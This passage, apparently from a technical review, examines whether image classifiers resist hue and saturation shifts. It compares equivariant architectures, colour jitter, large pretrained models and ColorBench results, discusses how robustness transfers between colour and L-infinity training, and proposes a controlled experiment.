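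### What the architecture adds to color jitter

Lengyel and colleagues tested their networks on pictures with hue shifts from −180 to 180 degrees and averaged the accuracy over all the shifts. They trained each network with and without color jitter, a common form of random color augmentation. A ResNet has several stages of layers, and the equivariant filters can replace ordinary ones in all of them or only in the first few. In the two-stage version, the network pools over the copies after the second stage and continues as an ordinary ResNet. These are the accuracies in percent:

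| Network | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, shifted | Flowers, original | Flowers, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7 | 85.3 | 66.8 | 13.4 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Ordinary, with jitter | 93.0 | 92.9 | 68.8 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Equivariant, two stages | 93.9 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 33.3 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Equivariant, two stages, with jitter | 93.9 | 93.8 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 68.7 |
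| Equivariant throughout | 93.7 | 90.9 | 68.2 | 33.3 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| Equivariant throughout, with jitter | 93.5 | 93.4 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 | 64.5 |

Color jitter helps more than the architecture does. On ImageNet, it raises the ordinary network's accuracy on shifted pictures by 12.4 points, while two equivariant stages raise it by 7.5. Adding those stages to a network already trained with jitter raises accuracy by only another 1.6 points. The gain is larger on Flowers, a dataset of 102 flower species, where the fully equivariant network with jitter beats the ordinary one by about 5 points on both original and shifted pictures.

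Jitter also improved accuracy on the original flower pictures, even though many species have a typical color. The training set is small, and seeing each flower in many colors probably helped the network learn petal shapes. AugMix, a general augmentation method, helped much less against hue shifts. It raised the ordinary network's accuracy on the original flowers to 75.5%, but accuracy on the hue-shifted ones was only 16.0%.

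Building color invariance into a network can lower its accuracy if it removes too much information. Lengyel and colleagues also tested CIConv, an input layer that computes color-invariant features. With this layer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 75.3% before hue shifts, which lowered it by less than half a point.

All these accuracies are averages over shifts, but an attacker looks for the shifts that cause errors. On Flowers, the equivariant network without jitter had accuracy peaks at 0, 120 and −120 degrees, so an attacker would choose hues between them. The averages are an even poorer guide to how the networks trained with jitter would do under attack. The ordinary network trained with jitter lost only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, while Hosseini and Poovendran's VGG16, also trained on random color shifts, lost 20.8 points to an attacker with 1,000 attempts per image. The saturation shifts in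 that attack explain some of the difference, but average accuracy can also stay high when many images fail at one or two hues each.

The equivariant networks also need more computation. Lengyel and colleagues made them narrower to keep the number of parameters about the same, but two equivariant stages still raise the computation for a ResNet-18 from 3.59 billion to 7.37 billion multiplications and additions per picture, and a fully equivariant network needs 10.32 billion. Adversarial training adds computation only during training, whereas equivariant layers add it every time the network classifies a picture. The narrower layers are a likely reason the fully equivariant network lost about 3 points on the original ImageNet pictures.

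Combining the equivariant architecture with adversarial training could reduce the computation needed to search over hues. If a network is exactly invariant to 120-degree shifts, the search only has to cover a third of the color wheel. Testing hues 12 degrees apart then takes 10 forward passes instead of 30, which saves about a third of the computation even if each pass takes twice as much. An ablation on Flowers is consistent with this: the equivariant network needed only mild hue jitter, and strengths above 0.2 made no significant difference. If that strength is a fraction of a full turn, as in PyTorch, it allows shifts of up to 72 degrees in either direction, slightly more than the 60 needed to cover the hues between the 120-degree shifts.

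### Shifting the picture instead of the filters

Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette avoid colors outside the RGB range by recoloring the input instead of the filters. Their network converts the image to HSL, makes $N$ copies with evenly spaced hue shifts, and passes them to equivariant layers. A hue shift in HSL is the same operation as in HSV and always gives a valid color. With four copies, Yang and colleagues measured an equivariance error more than three orders of magnitude lower than with rotated filters.

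The lower error makes a modest difference to accuracy. In one test, the networks trained on digits with hues between 0 and 240 degrees and then had to classify digits with the remaining hues. In another, they trained on artificial scenes of colored shapes, using half of the available colors. The test scenes used the other half, either everywhere or for the shape alone. These are the error rates in percent:

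| Network | Digits, familiar hues | Digits, new hues | Scenes, all colors new | Scenes, only the shape's color new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.54 | 57.38 | 51.25 | 26.66 |
| Rotated filters, 3 copies | 1.79 | 1.83 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rotated filters, 4 copies | 3.04 | 3.09 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Shifted pictures, 3 copies | 1.79 | 1.81 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Shifted pictures, 4 copies | 1.97 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

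With three copies, the two methods perform equally well, as expected, because 120-degree rotations were already exact. Shifting the picture helps when the designer wants a different number of copies. The test in the last column is the closest to region-aware recoloring, because only one object changes color. Both designs score almost perfectly on it, although a single shape in front of plain walls is much easier than a photograph.

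The same paper extends the idea to saturation and luminance, the paper's word for lightness in HSL. Unlike hue, these have minimum and maximum values, so the network treats them as positions on a line and uses three copies: one lower, one unchanged and one higher. The equivariance is only approximate, because values clipped at the minimum or maximum can't be recovered.

The saturation-equivariant network did best on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, whose pictures differ in saturation. When the test images came from a hospital absent from training, its error rate was 16.1%, compared with 28.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 19.1% for a version with both hue and saturation copies, and 28.8% for rotated filters, which handle only hue. In a test of luminance on photographs of toys, the error fell from 37.7% to 18.5% under unfamiliar dim light and from 33.9% to 25.1% under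 unfamiliar bright light.

On ordinary datasets the results are mixed. Four hue copies lowered the error rate on car models from 25.4% to 20.4%, but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 7.9% to 8.8%. Saturation copies raised it on Caltech-101 from 32.7% to 41.6%. On ImageNet, three hue copies lowered it from 30.7% to 30.3%. These results measure clean accuracy because Yang and colleagues didn't recolor the test pictures, though they describe the tests as generalization to color shift. Combining hue and saturation copies also multiplies the computation, since four hues and three saturations make twelve versions of every feature.

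### Do large pretrained models already ignore hue?

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on ImageNet's validation images. The models had 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. One test gave each image a single random hue shift, drawn from the whole color wheel. Another multiplied saturation by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9, a much wider range than GAT's.

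On average across the models, the hue shift succeeded on 13.1% of the pictures that a model had classified correctly, and the saturation shift on 3.1%. The table gives a selection:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training images (millions) | Clean accuracy | Hue success rate | Saturation success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-MAE | 112 | 1.2 | 52.3% | 33.6% | 8.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 (OpenAI) | 151 | 400 | 59.6% | 27.5% | 7.6% |
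| ResNet50 | 26 | 1.2 | 80.0% | 14.6% | 2.3% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 2,920 | 22,256 | 83.7% | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| DINOv2-S | 23 | 142 | 80.9% | 7.0% | 1.9% |
| SwinV2-L | 198 | 14 | 87.2% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2-L | 306 | 142 | 86.2% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2-G | 1,140 | 142 | 86.7% | 2.1% | 0.8% |

Size clearly helps within the DINOv2 family, whose models all learned from the same 142 million unlabeled images. More data alone helps less reliably. PaliGemma had over 150 times as many training images as DINOv2-S and more than 100 times the parameters, yet random hues fooled it more often. Adding 14 million images to the fine-tuning of another model, BEiTv2, made little difference: hue attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time without the extra images and 7.9% with them. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a formula to the average success rate of all their attacks, including masks and blurring. It estimates that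 a tenfold larger model lowers that rate by 12.5 percentage points, while tenfold more data lowers it by only 0.5.

The best pretrained models are nearly unaffected by random hue shifts, and a small network can be too if it is designed for that. On ImageNet, Lengyel and colleagues' two-stage equivariant ResNet-18 with jitter lost about 1% of its accuracy under hue shifts, with a hundredth of DINOv2-G's parameters. The 1% slightly understates the harm, because some images that were misclassified before recoloring are classified correctly afterward, which offsets some of the new errors. DINOv2-G is still the more useful model because its clean accuracy is 86.7%, compared with 69.4% for the ResNet-18.

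A 2.1% success rate for random hues is weak evidence of how often the worst hue would succeed. If the same 2.1% of pictures fail at every hue, a search over hues will also succeed on 2.1%. If every picture fails on its own 2.1% of the wheel, an arc of less than 8 degrees, a thorough search will succeed on all of them. The actual rate is somewhere between 2.1% and 100%, and the 2018 results are a reason not to assume the best case, since the full search fooled the VGG16 far more often than a single random hue did. Testing DINOv2-G at every 5 degrees on all 50,000 validation pictures would take 3.6 million classifications, a modest amount of computation.

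### ColorBench

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, tested 32 such models, and tested two of them again with step-by-step prompting. The robustness part of the benchmark has 493 pictures, each with a multiple-choice question whose answer doesn't depend on color. Every picture comes with nine recolored variants, made by shifting the hue in HSV by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in one of three regions:

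- The whole image, which is a global hue shift.
- The segment that the question asks about, which changes the object but not its surroundings.
- The largest segment unrelated to the question, which tests whether a change elsewhere distracts the model.

A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers correctly on the original and on all nine variants. The robustness score is the share of pictures that earn credit:

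| Model | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-0.5B | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, reasoning step by step | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 80.3% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 83.0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 86.2% |

LLaVA-OV-0.5B scored lowest and InternVL2.5-78B scored highest. Larger models tend to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between size and score, but there are exceptions such as InternVL2, which scored 78.7% with 40 billion parameters and 68.6% with 76 billion. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

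Liang and colleagues publish one score for all three regions together, so readers can't tell whether recoloring the object does more harm than recoloring its background, or whether either does more harm than a global shift. Scoring the three sets of variants separately would answer this without rerunning any model.

The score also mixes robustness with ability. A model that answers half of the original questions correctly and never changes its answers scores 50%, even though color has no effect on it. Zimmerli and colleagues avoid this by counting only pictures that the model originally classified correctly. ColorBench could do the same by dividing each model's score by its accuracy on the original questions.

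Inconsistent answers lower the score too. If a model answered correctly on each of a picture's ten versions 92.6% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right for only 46% of pictures, which is GPT-4o's score. Step-by-step reasoning raised that score by 23.7 points on the same pictures, so inconsistency may have caused much of the original shortfall. Asking each question ten times about the unaltered picture would show how much of the failure is unrelated to color.

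Requiring nine correct variants is stricter than averaging over random shifts, but far weaker than a worst-case search. All the variants use the same three angles, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so a model could fail at 45 degrees without lowering its score. A classifier with four hue copies and pooling would pass every whole-image test if it classified the original correctly, because its design cancels exactly those three shifts.

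## Testing whether robustness reaches beyond the trained shifts

Training on one perturbation set gives broader robustness if it also raises robust accuracy on changes left out of training. A table with one row for each kind of training and one column for each kind of test makes such gains easy to check for. When a cell's row and column use the same changes, high accuracy shows only that the training worked. The other cells measure broader robustness, and they have no results for networks trained on HSV shifts alone.

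### Training set against test set

Most of the figures in the table come from Hsiung and colleagues, who attacked CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s with one type of change at a time. The noise column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four L-infinity attacks. The figures for the 2018 search come from two VGG16s and the network of Mądry and colleagues, and those for ColorFool come from ResNet-110s.

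The last column comes from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), which tested ImageNet ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C, a set of pictures with common corruptions such as fog, blur and sensor noise. The column's figures are mean corruption errors, which compare a network's errors with AlexNet's, so lower is better. All other figures are robust accuracies in percent. A dash means a limited search found no published result.

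| Training | Hue, GAT's search | Hue and saturation, 2018 search | ColorFool | Brightness / contrast | L-infinity noise | Rotation | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.8 | 5.7 | at most 0.6 | 92.1 / 93.7 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 76.7 |
| L-infinity noise | 70.8 | 8.4 | at most 0.1 | 77.0 / 79.9 | 49.2 | 79.5 | 85.1 |
| Random HSV shifts | – | 69.1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Worst-case HSV shifts only | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
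| Region-aware recoloring | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| All six GAT attacks (GAT-f) | 81.2 | – | – | 80.1 / 79.7 | 38.7 | 78.3 | – |

The ColorFool figures are upper limits because its published success rates count every changed label.

The most important row, worst-case HSV shifts only, has no entries. The nearest published experiment is on house numbers, in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. It used a learned image model with two adjustable parameters that can vary the background color behind the same house number. The test pictures also differed from the originals only in color, so the experiment didn't test robustness to other changes. The tests of Lengyel and colleagues' networks trained with color jitter have the same limitation, since the recolored photographs differed only in hue.

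### From pixel noise to color

Most HSV shifts lie far outside the set that L-infinity training covers, so there is no theoretical reason to expect this training to help against them.

Hosseini and Poovendran attacked the L-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues to check that their shifts did not work simply by adding noise. The network's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so the attack succeeded on about 90% of the images the network had classified correctly, compared with about 94% for the VGG16. The two networks have different designs, so the small gap is not evidence that L-infinity training helped.

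Hsiung and colleagues compared networks of the same design. These are their attack success rates for ResNet-50s, in percent:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 14.4 | 19.3 | 34.3 | 39.9 |
| Saturation | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Brightness | 3.3 | 11.7 | 9.5 | 14.6 |
| Contrast | 1.6 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 10.8 |
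| Rotation | 8.0 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 19.9 |

L-infinity training made the network easier to fool in every row of the table. Hsiung and colleagues tested seven L-infinity-trained networks, including the WideResNets and those trained on SVHN, against these five attacks. In all 35 cases, the attack succeeded more often than it did against a standard network of the same design.

L-infinity training does more harm against contrast shifts than against hue shifts. On CIFAR-10, it raised the attack success rate fivefold for contrast but by only about a third for hue. *The Shape of Events* suggested that such training leaves a network more dependent on color. That may be true, but these results look more like a general loss of tolerance for large, smooth changes. This may be because L-infinity-trained networks often give the correct label only a small lead over the others, which many kinds of change can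 erase.

The results for ColorFool are similar. Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked three versions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110. The first had ordinary training, the second used a modified loss that restricts the network's internal features, and the third combined that loss with adversarial training on L-infinity noise. Across the three versions, the success rate of repeated L-infinity steps fell from 96.9% to 56.0% to 50.0%, while the success rate of the global color shift rose from 86.7% to 89.6% to 96.6%. ColorFool succeeded on 99.4%, 100% and 99.9% of images.

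ColorFool's success rate was already so high that it could hardly rise, so only the global shift can show whether the defenses made recoloring easier. Some of the global shift's ten-point rise may come from images that the defended network had already misclassified. In any case, the defenses that halved the success of pixel noise gave no protection against either color attack. *SCOOTER* reports a much lower success rate of 14.2% against an L-infinity-trained network, but it used the images the network was surest about, so its result does not contradict this finding.

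L-infinity robustness also poorly predicts which network will do best against other changes. Hsiung and colleagues took the ten best CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, a public ranking by L-infinity robustness, and ranked them again under GAT's combined attacks. The correlation between this ranking and the one under AutoAttack was 0.36 when the attacks were applied in random order and 0.38 when the attacker chose the order. With only ten networks, correlations that low could easily arise by chance.

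### From color to pixel noise

GAT trains on all of these changes, with the same ranges as in the tests, so its high scores in the table don't show that training on HSV shifts helps against anything else.

Its results on L-infinity noise are more informative, although GAT trains on that too. GAT starts from a network that is already robust to noise, so one can see what happens to that robustness when the other attacks join the training. These are accuracies under AutoAttack, in percent:

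| Dataset and network | L-infinity training | GAT, random order | GAT, scheduled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 52.5 | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 28.9 | 20.9 | – |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | 44.2 | 36.9 | 38.2 |

GAT's accuracy is lower in every comparison, by 6 to 12.5 percentage points. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the loss, because on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, AutoAttack's success rate on correctly classified images also rose, from 43.4% to 53.0%. Hsiung and colleagues see a trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to the other five changes.

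A weaker attack can hide this trade-off. On SVHN, GAT with scheduled order scored higher than L-infinity training under 20 steps of PGD (54.1% against 53.3%), but 6 points lower under AutoAttack. PGD alone is therefore not enough to test whether color training improves robustness to noise.

The loss may have little to do with color. GAT adds rotation, brightness and contrast as well as hue and saturation, and its training images never contain L-infinity noise by itself. The network has to handle noise on top of five other changes, which is a harder task for the same number of parameters. Training GAT again without hue and saturation, and then without the other three changes, would show which of them reduced the network's robustness to noise. The published numbers do rule out a gain from color shifts large enough to offset these effects.

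### Colored masks

Zimmerli and colleagues tested whether training on some altered pictures helps with others. They laid semi-transparent patterns of colored shapes over ImageNet pictures rather than shifting the hue. They then fine-tuned three ResNet50s for three epochs, with a pattern on half of the training pictures. The first network trained on a single pattern in one color scheme, the second on the same pattern in two color schemes, and the third on random patterns in those two schemes.

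The networks became robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to a new color scheme. With the color scheme from training, the network trained on a single pattern did well even on a different pattern at twice the training opacity, where it came close to the accuracy of six human participants. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that networks learn to ignore changes in geometry and changes in color separately.

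If the same held for HSV training, a network that had learned to ignore hue would still have to learn separately to ignore rotation or distortion. But the experiment is only an analogy for HSV training. The masks cover an object with foreign colors, whereas a hue shift changes the object's own. The networks also saw at most two color schemes, and the experiment did not search for the most damaging ones. HSV training covers the whole color wheel, so the network can't fail in the same way on an unseen hue angle. The equivalent of a new color scheme would be a different kind of recoloring, such as ColorFool's.

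### Why robustness might stay narrow

One argument for expecting little from HSV training is that the attacker controls only two numbers. Training can make the loss flat as those numbers change and leave it steep everywhere else. For a small change $v$ to an image, the loss rises by about $\nabla_x L \cdot v$. If $x(\delta,k)$ is the image after a hue shift $\delta$ and a saturation factor $k$, a loss that is flat under both satisfies

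$$\nabla_x L \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial \delta} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla_x L \cdot \frac{\partial x}{\partial k} = 0.$$

These are two conditions on the 3,072 components of the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. An L-infinity attacker can use all the components at once and raise the loss by about

$$\max_{|v_i| \le \epsilon} \nabla_x L \cdot v = \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

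If the gradient pointed in a random direction, two directions would account for an average of 2/3,072 of its squared length, or 0.07%, and removing that part would barely reduce the sum. Real gradients are not random, and a network that depends heavily on color may lose more. Training also applies the two conditions to every shifted version of every training image with one set of parameters, so it could change the network in other ways, though the conditions themselves do not require this.

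A network that receives only the value channel is perfectly robust to hue and saturation shifts, but this need not help it against noise. An attacker who raises or lowers all three components of a pixel by 8/255 changes its value by the full 8/255, so discarding color does not reduce the noise that reaches the network. If the layers after the input have only ordinary training, they have no protection against that noise. Brightness and contrast changes also reach them.

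Global HSV training doesn't guarantee robustness to region-aware recoloring either, because a global hue shift preserves the differences between hues. Suppose a picture shows a red boat (0°) on blue water (240°). Shifting every hue by 120° gives a green boat (120°) on red water (0°), and the two hues are still a third of the wheel apart. A network could learn to recognize boats partly by this difference and still withstand every global hue shift. An attacker who recolored only the boat would change the difference and could fool the network.

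Gray areas are another clue, because they stay gray under global shifts, at least when saturation is multiplied, as in GAT. A network may learn that one class of object usually has gray wheels and a colored body, whatever the body's color. ColorFool can disrupt this clue by tinting the wheels.

Experiments on other distortions support the argument. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained on one type of distorted image did better than people on that type but very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not even make them robust to uniform noise. These distortions were random, not worst-case, but searching for the worst case within the same narrow set might not have changed the outcome.

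In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, training on recolored images helped robots withstand colored spotlights, which were not among the trained changes. But a version trained without hue shifts also withstood the spotlights, so the result isn't evidence that the hue shifts helped.

### Why it might spread

The opposing argument depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that losing color makes the network use shape. The second is that using shape makes it more robust in general, since shape survives recoloring by region, changes of brightness and moderate noise.

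Texture is a problem for the first step. Recoloring a picture of a dog leaves the texture of its fur intact, and a network can learn to recognize fur in any color. Fine patterns in the value channel survive every HSV shift, so a network that can no longer use color may come to depend on them more. This could even make it more sensitive to pixel noise, which disturbs fine patterns most.

L-infinity training tests the second step, because it seems to move networks away from texture. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) pushed pixel values toward their extremes until little texture was left. (The paper calls this saturation, but it is not HSV saturation.) Networks with more L-infinity robustness held up better as the texture disappeared. In Hsiung and colleagues' results, however, L-infinity-trained networks did worse under hue, saturation, brightness, contrast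 and rotation attacks.

So a network can depend less on texture and still be easier to fool with color. Relying more on shape doesn't necessarily make a network rely less on color, so it isn't enough by itself to produce broad robustness. This evidence doesn't fully refute the shape argument, because L-infinity training also lowers clean accuracy and changes much else about a network. A network that no longer depended on either color or texture might behave differently.

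Adversarial training can also make a network worse on common corruptions. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, L-infinity training raised the mean corruption error from 76.7 to 85.1. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) likewise found that a network trained with TRADES was considerably less accurate than a standard network on 18 corruptions. The paper's own method, which also varies the style of the training images, did better on corruptions and still gave adversarial robustness. This slightly supports training with varied changes to an image's appearance, but style includes texture as well as color.

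Lower clean accuracy accounts for some of the damage. Kaufmann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of clean images correctly, and their L-infinity-trained one classified 54.5%. When the researchers applied eight kinds of distortion at random, without optimizing them, accuracy fell to 55.2% for the standard network and 40.6% for the L-infinity-trained one. These figures are 73% and 74% of the networks' clean accuracies, so L-infinity training reduced accuracy but barely changed sensitivity to these random distortions.

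### What unforeseen attacks show

ImageNet-UA, the benchmark introduced in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measures a network's robustness to attacks it was not trained on. In the first version of the paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one of eight attacks at a given strength. They scored each network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against that attack.

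For L-infinity training, they found a clear gain on unforeseen attacks, but only up to a point:

| L-infinity bound in training (of 255) | Clean accuracy | Score on L-infinity attacks | Mean score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
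| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The six unforeseen attacks were snow, fog, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, striped noise, and changes with a limit on their total size. Training with a bound of 4/255 tripled the mean score on them. Larger bounds, up to 16/255, made the network even more resistant to L-infinity attacks but less resistant to the others.

Adversarial training can therefore improve robustness to attacks outside its own set. But the unforeseen attacks, like L-infinity noise and unlike hue shifts, each adjust many values per image, such as the brightness of separate snowflakes. L-infinity training limits how a network responds to changes in many directions at once. Hsiung and colleagues' attacks adjust one value each, and L-infinity training made networks weaker against all five. If the number of values an attack adjusts matters this much, HSV training is more likely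 to help against other simple changes, such as brightness, than against noise, but this is a guess that the table has no results to test.

The falling scores at large bounds also suggest that a large HSV budget, such as a saturation range much wider than 0.7 to 1.3, could improve robustness to HSV shifts but reduce it elsewhere. An experiment on broader robustness should try more than one range, because a single badly chosen range could miss a gain.

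The first version of the benchmark has no HSV attack. The later version, by Kaufmann and colleagues, has one that runs PGD on the image's HSV values and smooths the result. Unlike a global shift, it can change different pixels differently. It is one of eleven extra attacks that don't count toward the benchmark's score, and the paper discusses no separate results for it. Some of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks were trained against the recoloring attack ReColorAdv. Comparing their scores with those of standard networks would be a quick first test of whether training against color attacks helps against unrelated ones.

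The later version uses a simpler score, the average accuracy under eight attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard network scored 7.4%, an L-infinity-trained one 39.8%, and one trained against several types of bounded noise at once 51.1%. Combining L-infinity training at 8/255 with PixMix, which mixes other structured images into the training pictures, raised the score from 41.4% to 47.4%. More variety in training helped in both cases, but Kang and colleagues had found that training against more attacks did not easily improve robustness to unforeseen ones, so how the extra attacks are added to the training seems to matter.

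Training methods designed for unforeseen attacks can still fail against hue shifts. Perceptual adversarial training, from Laidlaw and colleagues, allows any change within a limit on perceptual distance. On 100 ImageNet classes it scored 26.2% on the benchmark, compared with 25.0% for the best network trained against bounded noise. But when Hsiung and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way, hue shifts succeeded on 23.0% and 27.7% of correctly classified images, compared with 14.4% for a standard network. A large hue shift probably lies well beyond the perceptual limit, so the training would not have included one.

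Average and worst-case tests can also give opposite answers. These are results for ImageNet ResNet-50s:

| Training | Corruption error (lower is better) | Accuracy under eight optimized attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 3.0% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 85.1 | 10.0% |

AugMix and DeepAugment alter training images at random and greatly reduce errors on common corruptions, but they do little against attacks. L-infinity training helps against attacks but does little for corruptions. Random HSV augmentation resembles the first two methods, so it might well improve accuracy on corruptions without making the network harder to attack. Testing on corruptions and testing with attacks would then lead to opposite conclusions about whether robustness had broadened. Robustness is defined here as higher robust accuracy under attack, so testing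 with attacks is necessary, but results on corruptions are worth reporting too.

Given the published evidence, HSV training is unlikely to make a classifier much more robust to L-infinity noise. The evidence doesn't settle whether it helps against region-aware recoloring, which is much more similar to the shifts used in training.

### The missing experiment

Settling the question requires networks that differ only in their training. One could start from five separately trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s and make six copies of each. All copies would get the same number of further training steps:

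1. Ordinary training, to show what the extra steps do by themselves.
2. Random global HSV shifts within GAT's ranges.
3. The worst of ten global HSV shifts from the same ranges.
4. Ordinary training with only the value channel as input, to show the effect of losing color.
5. The worst of ten recolorings in which each region gets its own HSV shift.
6. L-infinity adversarial training.

The last two copies check the tests themselves. If training on region-by-region shifts doesn't improve accuracy under ColorFool, a failure of global HSV training to do so would mean little. L-infinity training provides the same check for noise. GAT starts from an L-infinity-trained network, but none of the first five copies should, because any robustness to noise might then come from the earlier training.

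The evaluator would then run the same tests on every copy. A fine grid over hue and saturation would measure robustness to the trained shifts, and a second grid with saturation factors from, say, 0.4 to 1.6 would measure it just outside them. For region-aware recoloring, the evaluator should run ColorFool with both random search and gradient steps. Brightness, contrast and rotation have one parameter each, so grids work for them too.

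Testing against adversarial noise requires smaller bounds than the usual 8/255, at which a standard network has 0.0% accuracy. An HSV-trained network will probably have the same accuracy at that bound, even if it is somewhat harder to fool. Running AutoAttack at bounds such as 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 could reveal a difference between the two.

Results on common corruptions should be reported separately for each type. Fog, for example, washes out color, so a gain on fog could come from the saturation shifts in training and would be little evidence of robustness to blur or sensor noise.

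The six kinds of training will lead to different clean accuracies, which could distort the comparison. The evaluator can therefore report both robust accuracy on the full test set and the attack's success rate on the images that all six copies classify correctly before the attack. CIFAR-10 images are too small for reliable segmentation, so the evaluator should repeat the ColorFool test on a subset of ImageNet, with networks trained there in the same way.

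It would be best to decide in advance how to read the results:

| Compared with ordinary training, worst-case HSV training improves accuracy on | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Global HSV shifts only | The network has learned to ignore the two trained parameters |
| ColorFool as well, but not noise, rotation or corruptions | It has become more robust to color changes in general |
| Other changes too, but no more than the value-only network | The gain comes from not using color, and the search adds nothing |
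| Other changes too, and more than the value-only network | The training has changed which other clues the network uses |

The last result would support the shape argument but not prove it. Researchers could test the argument further by cutting each picture into square tiles and shuffling them, which destroys the object's shape but keeps most of its texture. If HSV training makes a network depend more on shape, shuffling should lower its accuracy more than it lowers the accuracy of the copy with ordinary training. If accuracy rises instead, the network has probably come to rely on texture in place of color.

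Comparing training on random shifts with training on the worst of ten shifts would also show whether any broader gain requires a search. The two methods could help equally against ColorFool even if the search helps more against HSV shifts, because the search concentrates training on the few hues that fool the network, and those may have little in common with the changes ColorFool makes.

The experiment would need only modest compute. Training the six copies for 150 epochs each would take roughly 60 GPU-hours per starting network, or 300 for all five, at the speed of Hsiung and colleagues' training runs.

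A partial answer would take much less work, because Hsiung and colleagues released trained GAT networks. These networks weren't trained against ColorFool or blur. Testing a GAT network and the L-infinity-trained network it started from against both attacks would show whether training on six kinds of change improves robustness to another kind. If it doesn't, training on hue and saturation alone is unlikely to do better. A gain would be harder to interpret, because it could come from any of the six.
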